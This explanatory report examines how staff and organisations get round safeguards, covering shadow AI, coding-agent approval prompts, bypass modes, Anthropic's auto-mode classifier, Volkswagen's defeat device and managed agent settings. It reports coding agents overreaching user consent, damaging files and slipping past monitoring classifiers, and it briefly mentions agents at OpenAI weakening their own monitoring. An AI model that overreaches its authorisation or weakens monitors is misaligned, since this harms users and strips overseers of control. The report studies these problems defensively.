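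Some evidence suggests that safety staff find such assessments usable. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), five safety practitioners applied a related tool to 18 machines in four plants in Quebec. Their overall satisfaction score was 82 percent, which measures their opinion of the tool and does not show that workers bypassed fewer safeguards afterwards.

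The standard also covers only a limited adversary. The final draft of its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action", done by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, keys and adhesive tape. A text editor is just as readily available to a developer with access to the insurer's server. But the method is not designed to stop someone who plans a fraud and forges an approver's account.

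### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Staff can also avoid a safeguard without changing it, by doing the work somewhere else. Shadow IT means systems that staff use for work without the organisation's approval, and shadow AI means AI tools used the same way. Suppose a claims handler finds the approved agent slow and pastes a policyholder's medical letter into a chatbot on a private account. The insurer's payment limit, monitor and log remain in place, but none of them covers what the handler did. If the insurer requires staff to use the approved agent, this is circumvention, and inspecting the agent's configuration would not reveal it.

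Survey figures on shadow AI are easy to misread because surveys measure different behaviour. Imagine a company with 100 employees, of whom 60 use AI at work. Thirty have used a tool the company hasn't approved, and another 20 have used an approved tool through a personal account. Fifteen of those 50 knew they were breaking a written policy. A survey could accurately report that 30 percent of employees use unapproved tools, 20 percent use personal accounts, or 15 percent knowingly break the rules. As shares of the employees who use AI, those figures would be 50, 33 and 25 percent.

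The wording matters even more if a company has no AI policy, because a survey might class every tool its staff use as unapproved even though there is no policy for them to break. The results also depend on the source of the data, since network records miss what people do on their own phones and questionnaires miss what they don't admit. A sponsor that sells software for detecting shadow AI also has a commercial reason to prefer the question with the most alarming answer.

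Respondents to DGUV's machine survey estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, and 50.7 percent of respondents knew of at least one case that a superior also knew about. The second figure is a share of respondents, so quoting it as the share of unsafe machines would nearly double the estimate.

Strict controls on an approved tool may increase the use of unapproved ones. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls can prevent workarounds but also alienate staff. An insurer that tightens controls on its claims agent without fixing the delays should therefore check whether staff have moved their work to private accounts.

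### From passwords and guards to AI agents

None of these studies examined AI agents. Applying their findings to agents means assuming that agent safeguards burden staff, that staff respond to those burdens as nurses and machine operators did, and that they can change or avoid the safeguards. Concluding that easier safeguards would solve the problem also means assuming that these burdens are the main reason staff circumvent them.

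The first assumption holds for only some safeguards. Approval prompts and sandboxes can delay work, but a log running in the background takes almost none of the user's time. If agents resemble machines in this respect, staff will work around approval prompts more often than logs, just as workers defeat movable guards more often than light barriers. The most direct test so far is how developers respond to coding agents' approval prompts.

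It is also reasonable to expect staff to respond in similar ways. Each study has weaknesses, but the office interviews, hospital observations and factory inspections have different ones and reach similar conclusions. The machine studies are especially telling because operators worked around controls even though this put their own hands at risk. A claims handler who skips an approval faces no physical danger, and the loss falls on the insurer or a policyholder, although fear of dismissal might still restrain the handler.

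Staff may be more able to get around safeguards when the safeguards apply to AI agents. A nurse usually can't rewrite the scanner's software and has to use tricks such as a barcode on a cart. The insurer's developer can change the payment limit itself, and that single edit affects every claim until someone reverses it. But the edit can leave a clearer record than a barcode on a cart, as long as the developer can't erase that record.

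The evidence that easier controls reduce circumvention is weaker. In the study by Kirlappos and colleagues, 19 participants said they behaved securely because doing so took little effort or was already part of another process. For example, staff without fixed desks had to clear away their papers each evening anyway. These answers fit the theory, but the study was not an experiment. A better test would compare the number of workarounds before and after a company made its safeguards easier to use.

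Making a safeguard easy to use will not stop someone who benefits from bypassing or disabling it. One employee told Adams and Sasse that he used other people's passwords for certain transactions so that they would be blamed if anything went wrong. A simpler login would not have stopped him, because he wanted to avoid accountability. The same applies to a claims handler who shares the proceeds of false claims, or to a company that profits when its safeguards are off. Such people may be far fewer than those in a hurry, but they can do more damage, and studies of how common workarounds are provide little evidence about that damage.

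Making safeguards easier to use also helps indirectly against staff who intend harm. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that widespread rule-breaking makes signs of an attack hard to detect. If half the claims department borrows logins because new accounts take months, a thief using a colleague's login does not stand out. Issuing accounts on the first day would make a borrowed login unusual enough to investigate.

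## What users of coding agents do with approval prompts

Developers who use coding agents may see dozens of approval prompts a day, and the companies that make the agents can count the answers.

### Prompts, allow-rules and bypass modes

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, the agent reads files in the project without asking. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit a file, reach the network or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The developer reads the proposed action and approves or refuses it.

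A developer who tires of approving the same command can write a standing allow rule, which approves every command that matches a pattern. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs the project's tests. A broad one might cover every command beginning with "python". That permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. Users can also write deny rules, which block matching commands in every mode.

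Claude Code's bypass mode removes nearly all approval prompts. The tool displays a warning the first time someone uses the mode, and does not repeat it in later sessions once the user has accepted it. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a container without internet access. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, nicknamed "yolo", that removes both the prompts and the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, users can also turn off the prompts but keep the sandbox, which still limits what the agent can reach.

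### Approval rates and settings files

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence that users are inattentive. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive person would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which cannot get bored, approved 99.1 percent of real requests to act outside the sandbox. Plans are also a poor comparison, because a user who only wants a plan improved can choose "No, keep planning", which presumably counts as a rejection.

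The rules users write to avoid the prompts are more revealing. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule by hand, and Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have rules like the "python" one. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits nearly anything if the percentages are of all users, and about half did if they are of rule-writers.

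In addition, 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Those sessions were not necessarily all reckless, since some may have run in containers, as Anthropic recommends. The 25 percent figure also doesn't measure circumvention, because many of these users had no employer's rule to break.

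People who build these agents take the same shortcuts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed all commands beginning with "python". One had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of Codex in yolo mode.

Developers report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 percent said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, carelessly approving a harmless request does no damage, because the user will still check a dangerous one.

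### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users rely less on prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose as well, from 5 percent of turns among new users to around 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

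Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that legally requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. This is plausible for software, where a developer can test the result and often undo it. However, users mostly interrupted because of the quality or speed of the work. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Interrupting also comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database that nobody backed up.

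### An experiment with planted commands

To find out whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions on these commands with those of its classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action.

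The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier caught 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed about 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

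The testers added little as a backup to the classifier. They caught about 5 percent of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. A person who saw only the few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up, would produce this pattern. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start.

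The experiment has other weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it built the classifier and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. It does not say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the classifier's 89 percent rests on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements. The testers were also not working on their own code, and developers whose own work is at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the command was obviously dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which were advantages. These weaknesses could not easily explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 percent, but the 13.6 percent should not be treated as a fixed measure of human attention.

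People did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach. There were few prompts, each described an action in plain language, and participants should have refused more than a third of them. The stakes were also different. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport, which would do little harm.

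Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules and blocked only about 40 percent of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 81 percent of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. In a third group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven overreaching ones to the participants, who still approved 46 percent of them.

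Coding agents' prompts are harder to judge than Yan's. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the danger depends on the code in the file, which the prompt does not show.

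More frequent approval prompts can therefore make oversight worse, because they can exhaust a person's compliance budget within a single afternoon. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that requires a person to approve five actions with one that requires approval for hundreds. By the three-hundredth approval, the person is primed to click and may let a malicious action through.

### How the classifier replaces the prompt

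Auto mode, which uses the classifier, is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Actions that only read or search files run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can usually reverse them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Narrow allow-rules still apply, but Claude Code sets aside broad ones like the "python" rule, which would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

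The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also does not see the web pages or files the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that favours blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again with step-by-step reasoning. If it refuses the action, the agent is told and looks for a safer alternative. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

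Anthropic measured the classifier's errors in March 2026. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The second look cut this to 0.4 percent but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent, a trade-off Anthropic accepted. The 17 percent is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In each case an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

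In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

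Later results look better, but each used a different set of cases, so they do not form a trend. The classifier missed 11 percent of the commands in the tester experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

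Another test gives little evidence of how much auto mode's classifier helps, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, planted hostile instructions in material that the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even in bypass mode, which runs without the classifier, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

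The least favourable figures come from outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the unsafe actions, partly because the agent sometimes edited a project file that listed the jobs or stored objects, and the classifier does not review such edits. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say their results do not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose borderline cases of what the user had authorised. They tested a version from the spring, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its environment.

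OpenAI's equivalent has similar strengths and limits. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 90.3 percent of artificial overreaching actions and that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often. They warn that it "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

### Leaving the mode

Users can leave auto mode. In a terminal, one keyboard shortcut returns Claude Code to Manual mode, and a developer who wants no checks can start a new session in bypass mode unless an administrator has blocked it. The classifier never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but Anthropic notes that users can switch modes or run the command themselves.

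Auto mode gives people less reason to leave it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Removing the incentive to defeat the guard is the remedy that the machine-safety researchers put first. The article is marketing, but it includes customers who leave auto mode to be more careful, such as an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. It is unclear whether fewer people now use bypass mode, because Anthropic's 25 percent figure predates the change of default, and users who had already chosen bypass mode could keep it.

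### Is a prompt that people nearly always approve still a safeguard?

Approval prompts are a safeguard to the extent that people refuse the dangerous requests. The testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and one in twenty late in a long session. Bypass mode would have stopped almost none, but an organisation whose policy says that a person approves every action would assume that far more are stopped. The log would not reveal the mistake, because considered and reflexive approvals leave the same entry.

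An organisation can measure the difference by copying Anthropic's method. The insurer could occasionally insert a fake claim for 9,000 euros on an expired policy, make sure it cannot be paid, and count how often approvers refuse it. If they rarely refuse it, the insurer could send them fewer claims, show them the policy dates next to the amount, or stop counting the approval as protection.

With a coding agent, the developer who answers the approval prompt is normally the one who set the task. An attentive developer can use the prompt to catch the agent's mistakes, but it does nothing to restrain the developer. The classifier can refuse an action, but it mainly tests whether the user authorised it, and a user who names a blocked action and its specific risk can often clear the block. A developer may therefore be able to get the agent to do something the employer forbids by asking for it precisely.

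## When the organisation itself gains from switching safeguards off

Most of the developers who wrote broad allow-rules were probably just trying to save time. But an organisation can also make money by weakening a safeguard, which gives the managers who are supposed to enforce it a reason to get rid of it.

One test for telling convenience from gain is whether the person would still want the safeguard off if it took no time. The claims handler who splits an 8,000-euro payment would not, because instant approval would remove the reason for splitting it. But suppose the insurer's monitor flags refusals that don't fit the policy terms, and each flag leads the insurer to pay out money it would otherwise have kept. The monitor runs in the background and delays nobody. It costs the insurer money because it works, so making it easier to use would not remove the reason to switch it off.

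Internal controls are weak when an organisation gains from switching safeguards off, because the people who gain also oversee the controls. A developer who notices that the monitor is off will normally report it to a manager. If the head of claims ordered the change to protect a bonus, the report may go to the head of claims.

### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of exhaust pollutants, were about to take effect. In the US Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company admitted that supervisors had realised they could not build a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers. Engineers working under them instead wrote software to cheat the emissions tests.

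Regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected the sequence, the car ran its emissions controls properly. On the road the software cut them back, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with its larger engines, which on the road injected less of the fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides. This allowed a smaller fluid tank, more boot space and longer intervals between services, which helped to sell the cars.

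Managers approved the software without the authority to do so. US law required the company to disclose and justify any feature that weakened the emissions controls, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not certify cars with unjustified features of this kind, which it calls "defeat devices".

Several internal controls could have stopped the scheme. In the autumn of 2006 engineers objected and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode on the road. They explained this to two supervisors, one of whom was responsible for quality and product safety. Both told the engineers to destroy the document they had used. The engineers then improved the software's test detection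 by having it also check the angle of the steering wheel, which doesn't turn during a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told customers that the update was an improvement.

Outsiders exposed the software by measuring cars on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on motorways, city streets and hills in California. One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both had passed the official test cycle in a laboratory. The third stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads, where its emissions exceeded the limit by a factor of about 10. The project had about $69,000 in funding, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues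 (2016).

The road tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. California's regulator spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation, and Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed supervisors' instructions and told the Californian officials that some cars treated their emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device two weeks later. By then it had sold about 585,000 affected vehicles in the United States over seven years.

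The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* puts the criminal fine at $2.8 billion and civil settlements at $1.5 billion. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, reports that a German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sent two of them to prison. It isn't clear how far up the company people knew. The supervisors in the plea agreement all ranked below the parent company's management board, and the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies responsibility.

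Volkswagen may not have been alone. When the engine maker Cummins agreed to a proposed settlement, EPA said the United States and California alleged that more than 630,000 Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019 contained similar software.

### Diesel pickups with their controls removed

Vehicle owners can also remove emissions controls after purchase. Truck owners buy "delete tunes", software files that reprogram the engine to run without its filters and catalysts. The files also override the diagnostic system, so the "check engine" light stays off even when the hardware is gone.

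EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that people removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about ten years, roughly 15 percent of those originally certified with controls. It estimates that these trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of excess nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes, as much as 9 million additional trucks with working controls would emit.

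EPA based the count on sales records from 26 companies it had investigated. It assumed that each tune sold meant one altered truck, because sellers usually lock a tune to a single vehicle. Some buyers may never have installed theirs, which would make the figure too high. But the count leaves out sellers EPA had not investigated, other sizes of truck and partial tampering, so the true total is probably higher. EPA warns that the report does not estimate how common tampering is nationally.

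People tamper to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, to save fuel, or to get more power. EPA's 15 percent figure combines private owners and companies with fleets, so it is not a rate for organisations. The sellers' motive is easier to establish. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable monitoring software remotely and took in $4.3 million over two years. Its owner was sentenced to four months in prison and fined $25,000.

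The US government has since retreated from enforcement. In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no new ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations. The order relied on the legal theory that tampering with this software is only a civil offence, which EPA's career lawyers disputed. In June the president directed a rollback of emissions penalties (Marquette, 2026, *Trump directs rollback of emissions penalties for those who fix cars*). In July he pardoned nine people convicted of such offences, and one of the pardons concerned the $4.3 million business.

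Tampering is still illegal and can still bring civil penalties. But EPA also proposed in July to stop requiring trucks to slow down when they run out of the fluid that treats their exhaust. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which eight environmental groups submitted in August, call this slowdown the main means of ensuring compliance. The groups calculate that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles could be up to 38 percent higher between 2027 and 2055. The 2 percent is an assumption, and the groups oppose the proposal, but the calculation shows how a few vehicles without controls can outweigh many that comply.

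### Business on unrecorded messaging apps

US financial firms must keep records of their business communications, partly so that regulators can read them later. Staff at many firms discussed business on WhatsApp and similar apps on their own phones, and the firms kept no copies.

In September 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) penalised a group of large firms for failing to keep business messages. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) puts the total at $2.01 billion, counting the SEC's $1.1 billion, the CFTC's $710 million and an earlier $200 million from JPMorgan. The firms in the SEC's cases admitted the facts, including that they had not kept the "substantial majority" of these messages.

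The SEC kept finding the practice after the first penalties. In August 2024 it settled with 26 more firms for a total of more than $390 million, with individual penalties of $400,000 to $50 million, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC enforcement sweep regarding off-channel communications net 26 more settlements*. Another 12 firms followed in January 2025, for $63 million, according to Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million*. Some of the messages behind these later cases may date from before the first fines, so we can't tell from these cases how much the fines deterred anyone.

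The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (2024) notes that managing directors and partners exchanged off-channel messages with junior employees they supervised. Those employees could hardly be expected to report WhatsApp messages that their own bosses had sent.

The motive in these cases is less clear than at Volkswagen. Most staff probably used the apps for convenience, since their clients and colleagues used them. But the firms also avoided the trouble of enforcing the rule, and missing messages can protect a firm that has something to hide. The SEC said in an announcement, reproduced in Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications*, that the failure to keep records deprives it of the messages in its investigations. A practice that began as a convenience can therefore become useful to the organisation,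 which then has less reason to stop it.

The official recording systems kept storing whatever passed through them, and nobody had to tamper with them. Shadow AI likewise leaves an organisation's approved controls intact.

### When switching off pays

Economists describe the decision to break a rule for money with a simple condition. Let *G* be what the organisation gains, *p* the chance that someone detects the change, and *L* what the organisation loses if they do. Switching the safeguard off pays, on average, when

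*G* > *p* × *L*.

Suppose the insurer would gain 2 million euros by silencing the monitor that flags wrongful refusals, and would pay a penalty of 10 million if caught. It would break even on average if the chance of detection were 20 percent, so deterrence requires a higher chance. At 10 percent, the expected penalty is 1 million, leaving the insurer with an expected gain of 1 million. At 30 percent, it expects to lose 1 million. If the regulator also takes back the 2 million, the total loss on detection is 12 million and the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

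A larger penalty can make up for a low chance of detection only to a point. If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 40 million euros, which a small insurer might not be able to pay. A small penalty may fail even when detection is certain. The $25,000 fine on the diesel business was less than 0.6 percent of its revenue, so any real deterrent came from the prison sentence and the loss of the business.

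Volkswagen's settlements listed by the Justice Department total about $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 for each car sold in the United States. With a gain of $3,000 per car (an invented figure), cheating would have been profitable only if the chance of detection was below about 9 percent. The supervisors may have thought it was, expected a much smaller penalty, or not considered the company's losses at all.

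That last possibility matters because the people who make the decision rarely pay the penalty. The insurer's head of claims might earn a bonus of 50,000 euros if the monitor is silenced, while the insurer's shareholders would bear the 10 million penalty. The head of claims risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution, but only if an investigator can show who gave the order. Punishment can also come late. Volkswagen's former head of diesel engine development received a prison sentence of four and a half years in 2025, nearly two decades after work on the software began.

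The condition also changes once the safeguard is off. An insurer that confesses is certain to pay the penalty, while one that keeps quiet pays only if someone finds out. A heavy penalty therefore discourages the offence but encourages concealment afterwards. In April 2014, after the road tests, Volkswagen employees gave a supervisor a presentation that included the possible fines per vehicle, and the concealment continued for more than a year. Regulators can counter this by reducing the penalty for those who confess. In the August 2024 messaging cases, the SEC significantly reduced the penalties for three firms that had reported themselves, to between $1.6 million and $5.5 million.

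None of this predicts what a particular organisation will do. Many people obey rules they would gain from breaking, and the Volkswagen engineers who objected were not calculating their own advantage. But a safeguard that works only because managers are honest is not designed for cases like these, where the managers are the adversary.

### AI deployments so far

None of the AI incidents at Amazon, xAI and OpenAI is a confirmed case of a deployer weakening a safeguard for money. Nobody has shown that Amazon's target for Kiro use led anyone to remove a control. The changes to Grok had no evident link to revenue. At OpenAI, the agents themselves weakened the monitoring.

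Anthropic's switch from approval prompts to a classifier is closer to a case where the organisation gains from switching a safeguard off, because a coding agent that interrupts less is easier to sell. But Anthropic made the switch openly, so the change was authorised, regardless of the classifier's error rates.

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) provides some evidence of commercial pressure. It reports a survey of 804 senior decision-makers at large companies that use agents. Ninety percent said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, and two-thirds of the organisations lacked full visibility into what their agents did. Rubrik, a software company that sells tools for monitoring agents, supported the research. Even at face value, the answers describe safeguards that companies never finished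 building, not ones that they switched off.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such cases are rare. In 2013, nobody had confirmed a defeat device in Volkswagen's American cars, although the company had been selling cars with them for years. Most deployers also have no duty to tell anyone when they loosen an agent's configuration, so a profitable change might leave no public trace.

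### From diesel engines to AI agents

The case for worrying about AI deployers therefore rests largely on analogy. Organisations in other industries defeated safeguards when they stood to gain from it, had the means and did not expect to be caught. If AI deployers are in a similar position, some will probably do the same.

Only some AI safeguards give the deployer an incentive to switch them off, as emissions controls did for Volkswagen. A sandbox that stops a coding agent from deleting the company's own database protects the company, so it has good reason to keep it. But an insurer bears the cost of a monitor that flags wrongful refusals, while policyholders get the benefit. Volkswagen cheated because it could not sell its cars without passing an emissions test, whereas a deployer that faces no such requirement can drop the safeguard openly or never install it. A deployer gains from faking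 a safeguard once a regulator, customer or insurer demands it, so new rules for AI could reduce the number of deployments without safeguards and still increase the number with fake ones.

Altering an AI deployment is usually easier than altering a car. Volkswagen needed engineers, years of development and a fix for the breakdowns its software seemed to cause, and truck owners paid thousands of dollars to have their emissions controls removed. The insurer's developer can disable the monitor by editing a file. A deployer can't edit safeguards that the provider runs or trains into the model, but it may be able to switch to another provider or to a model it hosts itself.

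Detection is the most uncertain part of the analogy. Anyone could buy or borrow a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but outsiders can't test the insurer's claims agent that way. Policyholders see only the decisions on their own claims, and a single wrongful refusal looks much like an honest mistake. The insurer can also restore the monitor a minute before an inspection, while a truck owner who has thrown away a filter has to buy a new one. On the other hand, edit histories or the provider's records of requests may reveal the change, if the deployer can't erase or withhold them. Employees may also know about the change, and at Volkswagen an employee finally contradicted the company's story.

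No one has measured how often outsiders detect a weakened AI safeguard, so *p* in the deterrence condition is unknown. The cases from other industries can't supply it, because they include only organisations that regulators caught. They show that profit-driven circumvention can last for years and involve senior people, but for the same reason they don't show what share of AI deployers would attempt it. The 15 percent of diesel pickups is the closest figure to such a rate, but it combines private owners with businesses. It also comes from a country where an industry sold the tools for tampering, whereas an AI deployer would not need to buy any.

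## Settings staff cannot change alone

The insurer's developer can disable a monitor by editing a file only because the insurer lets one person edit that file alone. The insurer could instead keep the settings where the developer cannot edit them, or require a second person to approve every change. Companies that make coding agents offer the first arrangement under names such as "managed settings" and "requirements". Large software companies and drug laboratories have longer experience with the second.

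### Which setting takes effect

If the insurer's developers use Claude Code to maintain the claims software, managed settings override almost anything they type or save. These settings can reach a laptop by several routes, which Claude Code checks in order of priority. According to Anthropic, it looks first for a policy from a remote server, then for one from the device-management software that centrally configures the company's laptops, and then for a managed settings file on the machine.

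By default, Claude Code takes nearly all its rules from the first source that contains any and ignores the rest. The insurer might have a file on every laptop that stops the agent from reading medical records. If an administrator then sends out one new rule from the server, such as a ban on bypass mode, the new rule takes effect and the old file stops applying. This would be a misconfiguration, since nobody meant to remove the protection. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can avoid this by setting Claude Code to merge all the sources.

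Codex merges settings from its sources by default. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* gives the same ranking (cloud, device management, system file), but a lower layer can fill in any setting the layers above it leave blank. OpenAI uses all three routes for its own staff, which lets it keep a common baseline while testing different settings on particular teams.

Codex also distinguishes requirements from managed defaults. A requirement limits the values a user can choose. If the insurer permits two sandbox modes and a developer selects a third, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies the developer. A managed default only sets the starting value, which the developer can change during the session, so an administrator who wants to enforce the sandbox rule has to enter it as a requirement. In Claude Code, a managed choice of model is likewise only a default. To keep developers on approved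 models, the administrator also has to restrict the list of available models.

### When the policy does not arrive

A control that depends on a network connection needs a rule for what happens when the connection fails. It can fail open, which lets work continue without the control, or fail closed, which stops the work. The right rule depends on the control's purpose, so a fire exit should unlock in a power cut but a bank vault should stay locked.

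Claude Code's server-managed settings fail open by default. The program fetches them at startup and checks for changes every hour. If the startup fetch fails, it uses the last saved copy. A machine that has never fetched the settings starts without them, and the user sees a warning in interactive sessions. An administrator can instead require a fresh copy at every start, in which case Claude Code exits if it cannot get one. Anthropic cautions that nobody can then start the program while its server is unreachable. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement on a customer.

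Codex applies its cloud requirements on what OpenAI calls a "best-effort basis". It uses a saved copy if one is still valid and otherwise tries to fetch a new one. If the fetch fails, Codex continues without the cloud requirements and applies only those on the machine.

Claude Code is stricter when a policy arrives damaged. It refuses to start if a managed settings file is not in a valid format. If an administrator mistypes the value of a setting that has only one restrictive value, Claude Code generally applies the restrictive one. If it cannot read the list of forbidden actions, it also ignores the list of permitted ones, so a typing error does not leave the permissions in force without the restrictions. CoCo Desktop, an app from the data company Snowflake, still opens when its policy file is unreadable, but in a restricted mode that denies actions by default.

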